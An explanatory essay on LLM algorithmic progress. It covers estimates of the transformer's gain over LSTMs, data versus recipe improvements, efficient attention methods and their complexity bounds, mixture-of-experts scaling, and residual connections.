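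*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 model sizes and 10N times as efficient at 2025 model sizes, and nobody improves the algorithms in between. A method of this kind would still find a tenfold algorithmic gain over that period.

A commenter on that post objects that the data include many transformers of different sizes from different years, so the fit should find no progress if a 2022 model did no better than a 2019 model with the same compute. That is right in principle, but the largest runs were also the most recent, which makes the effects of time and compute hard to separate. Ho and colleagues tried versions of the fit in which the exponents change over time. These predicted the performance of unseen models about as well as the main version did, so we can't tell from the published results whether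 the gain grew with scale.

The different totals matter less. Even if the total gain is 22,000-fold, a 352-fold gain from the transformer makes up 59 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. The studies also compare the transformer with different models. Gundlach and colleagues use a plain LSTM of a kind that engineers could have built in 2012, while the data of Ho and colleagues include newer recurrent designs, which narrow the transformer's lead.

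### How far the lines reach

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that gains which grow with scale probably explain much of the progress he had measured, but he calls it heroic to extrapolate over five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation for the LSTM is even longer. On the fitted lines, an early transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and balanced data has a reducible loss of about 0.81 nats, and an LSTM would need about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. The largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10^17 FLOP, so the comparison assumes that the LSTM's line stays straight for eight orders of magnitude beyond the last measurement.

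A small error in the slope matters a lot over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents a quarter larger or smaller, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still made up most of the gain in every case, so the ranking of causes is more certain than the size of the gain.

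Another objection is that the LSTM had only one layer. Gundlach and colleagues also tested two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size they tried and had a shallower slope. That answers the objection at those sizes. But Google's translation system stacked several LSTM layers, and depth may help at sizes where nobody has made this comparison.

The test networks were also so small that most of the LSTMs' parameters were in the vocabulary table, which holds a vector for each of the 50,257 tokens. In the largest LSTM, each vector had 384 numbers, so the table took up about 19.3 million of the network's 20.5 million parameters and left only 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer had about 16 million parameters outside its table. A slope measured on LSTMs like these may be a poor guide to LSTMs with billions of recurrent parameters.

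Tuning could also have affected the results. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They began with a recommended recipe that used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Removing dropout lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 nats. Based on the fitted LSTM line, achieving the same drop by scaling up would take about eight times the compute. If other settings matter as much and their best values change with model size, tuning them could also change the line's slope.

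The short training texts probably favoured the LSTM. They were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs keep up with transformers near the start of a text. But error signals in the LSTM travelled back at most 32 tokens, which would have made it harder for the model to learn from even those short texts.

### Whitfill's objection to the 22,000

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the total from the published record treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. In reality, some have better algorithms than others, and developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. Because the fit doesn't account for these differences in skill, it attributes their effect to data or time.

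The direction of the error depends on whether skilled developers use more or less data than others. If they use more, the fit overestimates the effect of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less because they can win without it, the fit overestimates algorithmic progress. In a simulation with true progress of 45 percent a year, Whitfill estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

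He also offers a clue to the direction of the error. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues get about 0.04 from published models. They calculate the yearly gain in data efficiency by dividing the yearly fall in loss by this exponent, so if their exponent is nine times too small, their rate of progress is nine times too high. Data efficiency would then double about every seven years instead of every nine months. The small exponent also means a flat loss curve, which turns the transformer's 4.6 percent lower loss into a gain of 7.2. A steeper curve would shrink that figure too.

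Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of model sizes in their data. Even so, Ho later described the objection in the Epoch AI article as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Some developers need much less compute than others to reach the same performance. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson measured this difference in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), using benchmark and training data for 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. They separated the effect of the developer from that of the release date, as MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) explains, and estimated that developers' private methods changed the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to 61.

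### Data against model recipes

Neither the 22,000 nor the 3,360 figure measures the contribution of better training data. Ho and colleagues cannot distinguish the effect of better data from the effect of using the same data better, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most recent progress, in an essay reposted as *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that he describes as practically identical to Meta's older Llama 2 in architecture and training setup, yet far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to more data and to data chosen to match the skills that developers test. AI companies also pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and Millidge puts the yearly revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about a billion dollars each. He has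 no controlled measurements, but he proposes training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind in 2026. As noted earlier, they found that at 10^19 FLOP, changes in data raised efficiency by a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025, and changes in model recipes by a factor of 3.7. They used the same tokeniser and a context of 2,048 tokens in every run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, rather than by loss, because losses on different training texts are not comparable.

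Even their oldest recipe was a transformer, so the 3.7 figure cannot include any gain from the switch from LSTMs, and a large gain from that switch is still possible. The result fits well with the finding that later changes to the transformer saved little compute.

The two factors also overlap, so multiplying their separate gains gives too high a total, as it did with the ablations. Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year from the newest recipe on the newest data, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44-fold.

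Patel and Han give several reasons for caution. Their models were small, and large models may have enough spare capacity to learn from text that would make a small model worse. Some changes to the model help only in larger runs or on longer texts, and others reduce the cost of running a model, which the experiment did not measure. Patel and Han also used only one recipe and one text collection for each year, with limited tuning. Results on coding or problem-solving tests might also have favored quite different data.

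*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) provides direct evidence that the benefit of one kind of data improvement, filtering, fades with scale. It compares models trained on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with models trained on five filtered versions of that sample. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But after many passes through the text, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered version.

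Mohri and colleagues estimate that at around 10^30 FLOP, training without a filter could become the best choice for a full archive of 240 trillion tokens. That is far more compute than any training run has used so far, so filtering should remain useful for some time. But a gain from filtering measured at 10^19 FLOP could shrink long before training runs reach 10^30.

A cruder comparison also suggests a large role for data. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and by early 2026 a small open project called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits the observed 600-fold saving into guessed factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software optimisation and 8 for data. Both models are transformers, so this comparison also doesn't measure the gain from the transformer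 itself.

### Exponential progress or none

The choice of baseline affects the size of the gain and, when the gain grows with compute, can also determine whether there seems to be any progress at all.

Suppose a developer settles on one design, a modern transformer with mixture of experts, and trains a larger version every year, with no new discoveries after the first year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how the design's efficiency advantage changes if compute grows by a factor of about 4.1 each year, the historical trend. Compared with an LSTM, the advantage grows by about 63 percent a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it stays at a factor of two, so by that measure there is no progress. (They assume that the gain from mixture of experts is constant, which later work disputes.)

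The efficiency gain also depends on the level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone training models with 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period could amount to a factor of only about 20. Hardware performance that doubles every two years improves more than that in a decade, by a factor of 32. Forethought used the first version's higher totals to compare a developer whose compute grew along the historical trend from 2017 to 2025 with one who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The first gained a factor of 21,400, and the second gained a factor of 155, most of it from the transformer.

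*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme model of this kind, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and after that a developer needs more compute to benefit from them. The paper treats the work of Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive proof that a single multiplier is the wrong model of progress. One set of small LSTMs can't support so strong a conclusion, though the speech results are also evidence against a single multiplier.

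The performance level that researchers choose as their target has a similar effect. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60 percent and every 0.67 months for 88 percent. For language models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does not test for changes of slope because too few of its starting models covered a wide range of compute.

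Gains from algorithms look much smaller when measured from 2022 than from 2012, because transformers were already standard by 2022 and the switch from LSTMs no longer counts as progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that improvements shared across the field raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between 2022 and 2025, while the compute used for the leading models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000.

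## What did efficient attention change?

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, and a model must store a record of all of them as it writes. Since 2017, engineers have sharply reduced the computation and memory this requires. That made long texts practical but probably had little effect on the loss a model reaches with a given amount of training compute. Long texts became much more important once models began to reason at length and work as agents.

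### Two costs that grow with length

A hypothetical model of fairly ordinary size might have 70 billion parameters, 60 layers and 64 attention heads per layer, with 128 numbers in each query, key and value. To process a new token, each head multiplies the token's query by the key of every earlier token and adds that earlier token's weighted value to a sum. This takes about 512 operations per earlier token in each head, or about 2 million across all heads and layers. Applying the weights takes another 140 billion operations per new token, two per parameter, however long the text is.

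| Length of text in tokens | Attention operations per token, on average | Attention's share of all operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 billion | 3% |
| 128,000 | 126 billion | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 983 billion | 88% |

Attention's quadratic growth therefore hardly matters at a few thousand tokens, but at a million it accounts for most of the bill.

The other cost is memory. A model that is writing stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. The size of the cache in bytes is

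2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 counts one key and one value. KV heads are sets of keys and values, and a layer can have fewer KV heads than query heads. With 60 layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128, one million tokens and 2 bytes per number, the cache for a single text takes 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 1,000,000 × 2 bytes, or about 246 GB.

The hardware has to read that whole cache for every token the model writes. At 8 terabytes a second, this takes about 31 milliseconds, so the model can write at most about 32 tokens a second, even if its other work took no time. The weights take up another 140 GB at the same precision, but reading them once can serve many texts at the same time, while each text needs its own cache. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues point out in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) that for long texts, writing the output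 often takes longer than reading the input, because a model can read its input in parallel.

### FlashAttention

Processing a long input also wastes time moving data to and from memory. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the table of scores for one head has about a billion entries and takes 2.1 GB at 2 bytes each. The queries, keys, values and outputs of that head together take only 34 MB. A straightforward program writes the table to the chip's main memory and reads it back to apply the softmax. It then writes out the weights and reads them back to multiply them by the values, and the arithmetic units are idle for much of the time these transfers take.

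FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, never writes out the full table of scores. It cuts the queries, keys and values into tiles that fit in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, and processes the scores one tile at a time. *MpFA* (2026) describes a version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips with blocks of 128. In this version, two tiles of scores and two of outputs fill the 256 KB of on-chip memory available to each group of threads.

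The softmax complicates this because it divides by a total over the whole row, while the program processes only part of the row at a time. FlashAttention therefore keeps three running quantities for each query: the highest score so far, the total of the exponentials and the weighted sum of the values. It subtracts the highest score from each score before taking the exponential, to prevent overflow. If a later tile contains a higher score, the program multiplies the old total and the old sum by e^(old maximum − new maximum) to put them on the new scale.

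The earlier example of "Anna lost her" shows how the correction works. The scores for "her" were 2 for "Anna", 0 for "lost" and 1 for "her", with values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). Suppose the first tile holds "lost" and "her". The maximum is 1, the total is e^(−1) + e^0 = 1.37, and the weighted sum is (5, 8.68). The second tile holds "Anna", whose score raises the maximum to 2. Multiplying the old total and sum by e^(−1) gives 0.50 and (1.84, 3.19). "Anna" then adds 1 to the total and (10, 0) to the sum, giving 1.50 and (11.84, 3.19). Dividing the sum by the total gives (7.9, 2.1), the same output as before.

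The result is exact apart from rounding, and the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the input length. In training, the program does some extra arithmetic because it recomputes the tiles during the backward pass instead of storing them. This is still faster, because the chip can do that arithmetic in less time than it would take to fetch the stored table.

Later versions of FlashAttention were adapted to changes in the chips. According to the survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Blackwell doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, while the units that compute exponentials and the on-chip memory improved more slowly. FlashAttention-4 is therefore limited by the softmax and its memory traffic. It replaces the slow exponential unit with polynomial approximations and applies the running correction only under certain conditions instead of at every tile.

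*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) removes most of the remaining corrections by subtracting a fixed amount instead of the running maximum. On an Nvidia B200, its program is 7.3 percent faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases of up to 32,768 tokens. Without a mask, it is 13.0 percent faster on the forward pass and 10.4 percent faster on the backward pass. With the mask that language models need, it is 8.0 percent faster on the backward pass but 1.5 percent slower on the forward pass. These small gains suggest that exact attention can't get much faster on this chip.

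### Smaller entries, then fewer of them

In the 2017 design, every head had its own keys and values. With 64 KV heads, the cache in the example would take nearly 2 TB. Grouped-query attention makes each group of query heads share one set of keys and values, and groups of eight give the 246 GB calculated above. If all 64 heads share a single set, as in the 2019 variant that lost some quality, the cache shrinks to 31 GB. Sharing doesn't change the number of query–key comparisons.

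Latent attention, which DeepSeek used in its earlier models, compresses the entry instead. For each token and layer, it stores one short vector c, which learned matrices can turn into the keys and values of all the heads. If c has 512 numbers, compared with 2,048 for eight keys and eight values, the cache falls to 61 GB. The model can also compare queries with the stored vectors directly, without rebuilding the keys. If a key is Uc, its product with a query q is q·(Uc) = (Uᵀq)·c, so the model can transform the query once and use the result for every comparison. Each comparison then covers 512 numbers instead of 128, so the method needs more arithmetic but less memory traffic.

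Both methods still keep an entry for every token and compare every query with all of them. Sparse attention reads only some of the entries. The simplest kind, a sliding window, reads only the most recent few thousand tokens, much as Vaswani and colleagues had suggested. In DeepSeek-V3.2, the selection is learned. A small scoring network (the indexer), which takes little compute, rates all earlier tokens, and the full attention operation reads only the highest-rated ones.

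This saves less than it might seem to. The indexer still processes every earlier token, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length, though each token takes far less computation than a full comparison. The cache stays as large as before because a later query may use any token in it. If the indexer doesn't select a relevant token, the layer cannot recover it.

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, both of which accept a million tokens. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a design that merges neighbouring tokens in the cache, so there are fewer entries to store and search.

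Its layers use two kinds of attention. In compressed sparse attention, a learned weighted average merges every 4 tokens into one entry, so a text of a million tokens leaves 250,000 entries. An indexer rates these entries, and each query attends only to the highest-rated ones. Heavily compressed attention merges 128 tokens at a time, which leaves about 7,800 entries, few enough for every query to attend to all of them. Both kinds also use a sliding window to give each query the most recent tokens uncompressed, since a model often needs their exact wording.

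Hugging Face, which hosts the model's files, reports in its post *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the first two of V4-Pro's 61 layers use heavy compression and the rest alternate between sparse and heavily compressed layers. Excluding the windows, a layer therefore holds an average of about 125,000 entries for a million tokens, nearly all of them in the sparse layers. Most entries use one byte per number instead of two, and the indexer uses half a byte.

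At a million tokens, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's operations per token and 10 percent of its cache. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10 percent and 7 percent. V4-Pro uses more parameters per token than V3.2, so its saving must come from attention. Hugging Face puts V4's cache at roughly 2 percent of what grouped-query attention with 8 KV heads would need at 2 bytes per number. That would reduce the 246 GB cache in the example above to about 5 GB. These are savings in operations and memory, and a real system may gain less speed than they suggest.

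Compression can also lose information. On a test where the model must find the right one of eight similar passages in a long text, V4-Pro scores above 0.82 at lengths up to 256,000 tokens but only 0.59 at a million. The test doesn't isolate the effect of compression, since a model with full attention might also do worse at that length.

The merged entries also complicate the software that runs the model. Some systems generate text faster by guessing several continuations and discarding the wrong ones. When each token has its own entry, the system can discard a guess by deleting its entries. But in V4 an entry can combine several tokens, so it is valid only for the exact text that produced it, as *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains.

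### Must exact attention take quadratic time?

Duman Keles and colleagues proved in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) that nearly exact attention takes about quadratic time in the number of tokens n if a well-known conjecture, the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), is true. This is a reason to doubt that an algorithm could avoid most of the n² comparisons, even though attention's inputs and outputs grow only in proportion to n.

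Alman and Song proved a sharper version in 2023. It covers heads whose size grows like log n and whose queries and keys have entries of up to about √(log n). Again assuming SETH, for any q above zero there is a constant C such that no algorithm can guarantee an error below n^(−C) in n^(2−q) steps. If the entries are slightly smaller, their algorithm computes attention very accurately in nearly linear time.

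The proof uses attention to search for close vectors. Given two sets of n binary vectors, one can use the first set as queries and the second as keys, scaled so that the closest pairs get by far the largest weights. A close pair can then be identified from the output. A fast attention algorithm would therefore find close pairs quickly, but Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2018 that, under SETH, finding even an approximately closest pair takes nearly n² time.

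SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most k of the variables. Trying every combination of values takes about 2^n steps. SETH is the hypothesis that for every ε above zero, there is a k for which no algorithm can solve k-SAT in fewer than about 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

SETH turned out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms that solve k-SAT for any fixed k in 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to constants in the exponent. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's algorithm, described in *A 2^o(n) Time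 Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies checked their proofs by computer.

The attention theorems are still correct as conditional statements, but SETH, the condition they assume, is false, so on their own they no longer rule anything out. As Fortnow points out, SETH's consequences may still be true. One of them is that the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether a set of n binary vectors contains two with no 1 in the same position, takes nearly n² time to solve. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that this conjecture is still open and that nobody knows how to use the new k-SAT algorithms to refute it.

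Several lower bounds for attention need only the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which is weaker than SETH. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) derives its bounds from SETH by way of orthogonal vectors and a related search problem. In *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, Huang and Chen (2026) use the orthogonal vectors conjecture directly to obtain a nearly quadratic bound for heads whose size grows with n, however slowly. Alman and Song's bound also holds under the weaker conjecture, because Rubinstein's proof about close pairs starts from orthogonal vectors.

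Decades without a faster algorithm are weaker evidence for that assumption than they were a year ago. Also in October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two other central conjectures of the field with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. The method doesn't speed up orthogonal vectors.

Even if the assumption is sound, the bound would have little bearing on practical models, because it concerns guarantees for every possible input, including inputs that nobody would write. Haverbeck and colleagues strengthened it by showing that, under SETH, no fast algorithm can guarantee even an error below 1/2 when values lie between 0 and 1. But a method that exploits regularities in real text doesn't need such a guarantee. The bound also ignores constant factors, so heavily compressed attention is still quadratic even though it makes only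 about 1/128 of the usual comparisons.

The theorem also does not cover other operations. Duman Keles and colleagues showed that attention takes linear time if a polynomial replaces the exponential in the softmax, and linear attention makes a similar substitution. Only experiments can show whether such a model predicts text as well as one that uses the standard softmax.

Theoretical speed-ups can be just as far from practical use. Huang and Chen give an algorithm that runs in less than n² time for every fixed head size d. Its exponent is 2 − 2/(k+1), where k is d/2 rounded down. For heads of size 2 or 3, the time is nearly linear. For heads of size 128, the exponent is 1.97, which would make attention about 1.5 times faster at a million tokens, before counting the algorithm's considerable overhead.

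### Longer texts at much the same loss

With FlashAttention, the model computes the same function as before, so loss per training operation cannot improve. Like a faster chip, FlashAttention only speeds up those operations. The methods that shrink the cache mainly help when a model is generating text. Sparse attention does remove operations from training. In the invented model, removing all of attention's compute without changing the loss would cut training compute by a factor of 1.03 on texts of 4,096 tokens, 1.9 at 128,000 and 8 at a million.

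Developers usually do most of their pretraining on fairly short texts and move to longer ones towards the end, so the realistic gain is near the bottom of that range. The gain depends on the length of the texts, not the size of the training run, so by itself it gives no reason to expect a steeper scaling law. Longer contexts can also lower the loss, since Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers predict tokens better later in a text. This helps only where the distant text contains something useful.

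DeepSeek-V4 scores better than V3.2, but this doesn't show that efficient attention improved performance, because DeepSeek also changed the optimizer and the residual connections and trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Even with all of these changes and large savings in attention, the model's reasoning was about three to six months behind the leading models of the time, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

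The main value of efficient attention is that it lets models think for longer. A reasoning model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it answers, and V4's most thorough mode needs a context window of at least 384,000 tokens. An agent's context also fills with the results of its own actions, such as web pages and program output, and every later token has to attend to all of it. V3.2 discarded its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, but V4 keeps that reasoning during work with tools, so an agent can continue a long task without redoing it.

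Smaller caches also affect reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many long attempts at each task. Hugging Face describes a DeepSeek cluster that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, or isolated test environments, at once. The number of attempts that can run together depends partly on memory. A machine with 1 TB available for caches can hold four texts of a million tokens each if every text takes 246 GB, or about 200 if every text takes 5 GB.

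## What have mixture of experts and better residual connections added?

The largest open models now use mixtures of experts in place of the transformer's feed-forward layers, and several also change the residual connections, which pass each layer's results on to later layers. Estimates of the training compute saved by mixture of experts range from 2-fold to 20-fold or more, and the saving probably grows slowly with scale. The newer residual connections seem to save about another 1.25-fold, with no sign that this saving grows with scale.

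### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer, and these networks hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks side by side, called experts, plus a small router. For each token:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
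2. It keeps the highest-scoring experts, say two out of eight, and skips the rest.
3. Each chosen expert processes the vector as an ordinary feed-forward network would.
4. The layer adds the experts' outputs, weighted by a softmax of their scores.

Many designs also have one or two shared experts that process every token. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so nobody assigns each expert a subject.

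A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters include every expert, but only some of them, called the active parameters, process a given token. Training compute depends on the active parameters. If a layer has eight experts, each as large as the feed-forward network they replace, and the router picks one for each token, the layer has eight times as many parameters but does about the same amount of arithmetic per token.

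Routers tend to overuse a few experts. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so the experts chosen most often early in training improve fastest and the router then scores them even higher, while others stay almost untrained. The chips that hold the overused experts also become a bottleneck. One remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. Another is to add a small bonus to each expert's score, which rises while the expert is underused and falls while it is overused.

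Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 896 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses 16 of them per token. The idea is older than the transformer. Noam Shazeer and colleagues brought it to language modelling in 2017, with a layer of experts between LSTM layers. In 2020, Google's GShard applied it to a transformer of more than 600 billion parameters, with two experts per token. Figures from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card show that later designs use more and smaller experts.

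| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 8 of 384 |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 8 of 256 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 |

K3 uses under 2 percent of its routed experts for each token but 3.7 percent of its parameters, because every token also passes through the attention layers and the two shared experts.

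Smaller experts give the router more combinations to choose from for the same compute. There are 28 ways to pick two experts out of eight. If each expert is split in half, there are 1,820 ways to pick four out of sixteen.

### Two-fold, seven-fold or twenty-fold

Gundlach and colleagues give the lowest of the three main estimates, a constant factor of 2, which they took from earlier comparisons, including one of image models. They excluded a study that found larger gains because it did not compare models at equal compute, and they said newer designs might gain more at larger scales.

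Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group, using up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP for the scaling experiments. They varied the share of active experts from 100 percent down to 0.8 percent while holding the compute per token fixed, and the loss kept falling as the share shrank. Splitting the experts into smaller ones also lowered the loss up to a point, but further splitting raised it. That point came sooner when the router spread tokens unevenly. Their fitted formula predicts a gain of just over 7 times at 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.1 percent of its experts active.

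To test the prediction, they trained a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by less than 0.01. The mixture of experts averaged 45.5 on the benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, although the dense model scored 48.0 to the mixture's 35.7 on one set of hard reasoning tasks. Since both models read the same amount of text, the factor of seven is the ratio of their active parameters. A dense model of another size, trained on less text, might have reached the same loss with less compute.

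The highest estimate comes from Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They put the gain at 20 for a budget of 10^20 FLOP and at more than 40 beyond 10^25. Their formula extends the usual scaling law:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters outside the vocabulary table, D is the number of training tokens, and c is the irreducible loss. G is the granularity, or how many times smaller each expert is than an ordinary feed-forward layer. A larger G lowers the part of the loss that depends on model size.

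These estimates are further apart than they look, because they refer to different budgets. At 10^20 FLOP, the formula of Tian and colleagues gives a gain of only about 4.5, compared with the 20 reported by Krajewski and colleagues. Tian and colleagues explain the gap partly by training settings, which they tuned for each budget and Krajewski and colleagues kept fixed. A dense model with poor settings makes the mixture of experts look better. They also note that the earlier experiments used sparser layers, with one part in 64 active instead of one in 32. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five variables that a scaling law for these models could include, among them total parameters, active parameters and data. Each of the five earlier laws it compares leaves out at least two.

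The sevenfold figure seems the best guide to a well-tuned modern design at 10^22 FLOP, since it comes with a direct test near that scale. The factor of 2 describes older designs.

### Does the gain grow with compute?

Both scaling studies find that the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. In the formula of Tian and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.26 at 3.1 percent activation. Krajewski and colleagues project that the gain will rise from 20 to 40 over five orders of magnitude of compute, which is a factor of about 1.15 per tenfold increase. The corresponding factor for replacing LSTMs with transformers was between 2.1 and 2.4, so mixture of experts steepens the scaling curve only slightly by comparison.

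The exponents support much the same conclusion. When model size and data grow in the best proportion, the coefficients from Krajewski and colleagues imply that reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.063) for dense models and C^(−0.065) for mixtures of experts. The same coefficients give a gain of about 19 at 2 × 10^20 FLOP but only about 28 at 5 × 10^25, so the gain may grow more slowly than the headline figures suggest, although rounding in the published values affects estimates over such a wide range.

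Such a small difference in slope is hard to establish. Krajewski and colleagues trained no model larger than 3.7 billion parameters, and their fit has an irreducible loss of 0.47 nats, far below the 1.7 to 2.0 in most other fits. Tian and colleagues used a power law with no irreducible loss. Either treatment of irreducible loss could distort an extrapolation to the largest runs.

An earlier scaling law, published by Clark and colleagues in 2022, predicted that dense models would overtake mixtures of experts at large sizes. Clark and colleagues had trained models of every size on the same amount of data, 130 billion tokens. Both later studies attribute the prediction to this fixed amount, because mixtures of experts learn more slowly at first and need more text to show their advantage. When each model had enough data, neither study found a size at which dense models were better.

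If the gain does grow, a developer who keeps scaling up one mixture-of-experts design at the historical growth in compute increases its advantage over the dense transformer by about 15 percent a year, whereas Gundlach and colleagues calculated no increase. Forethought also interprets the two scaling papers as evidence that the gain grows, but does not settle which exponent is right.

### What the saved arithmetic costs

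None of these estimates include memory. A mixture-of-experts model must store every expert, including those that a given token does not use. The 17.5-billion-parameter model in the Ant Group test needed a seventh of the dense model's arithmetic but nearly three times the space for its weights. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 TB, while a dense model with as many parameters as K3 uses per token would need 52 GB.

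Using only a few experts per token also saves less memory traffic when a system serves many users at once, because different tokens use different experts. If 100 tokens each picked 16 of 896 experts at random, together they would use more than 80 percent of the experts, and the chips would have to read most of the layer's weights.

A large model's experts are spread across many chips, so each token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results have to travel back. Waiting for these transfers can leave arithmetic units idle. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, current systems limit which machines a token can reach and overlap the transfers with computation. K3 also uses a design called LatentMoE, which compresses each vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the routed experts process it. This should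 roughly halve the traffic.

Smaller experts require more routing work. In one timed comparison on Nvidia A100 chips, Krajewski and colleagues got the best results with experts one-eighth the usual size. At one-sixteenth, the extra routing outweighed the benefit of smaller experts. A laboratory with slow connections between its chips may therefore save much less than sevenfold in time or money.

### Why very deep networks needed a shortcut

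Mixture of experts makes each layer larger. Residual connections, which the transformer took over from image recognition, made it practical to stack many layers.

Before 2015, adding layers to an already deep network often made it worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that the deeper networks had higher error even on their training images, so overfitting was not the cause. A deeper network can always match a shallower one by copying its layers and letting the additional ones pass their input through unchanged, but training failed to find that solution.

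Their remedy was to add each block's input to its output:

y = F(x) + x

F is what the block computes, usually with two or three layers. To pass its input through unchanged, the block now only has to drive its weights towards zero, which is much easier than learning to reproduce x through several nonlinear layers. The addition needs no new parameters and almost no compute. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it had these effects on the error rate:

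| Depth | Without shortcuts | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Kaiming He and colleagues then built a residual network with 152 layers, eight times as many as the earlier VGG networks, that used less computation per image. A combination of several residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition. Its top five predictions omitted the correct label for 3.57 percent of the test images.

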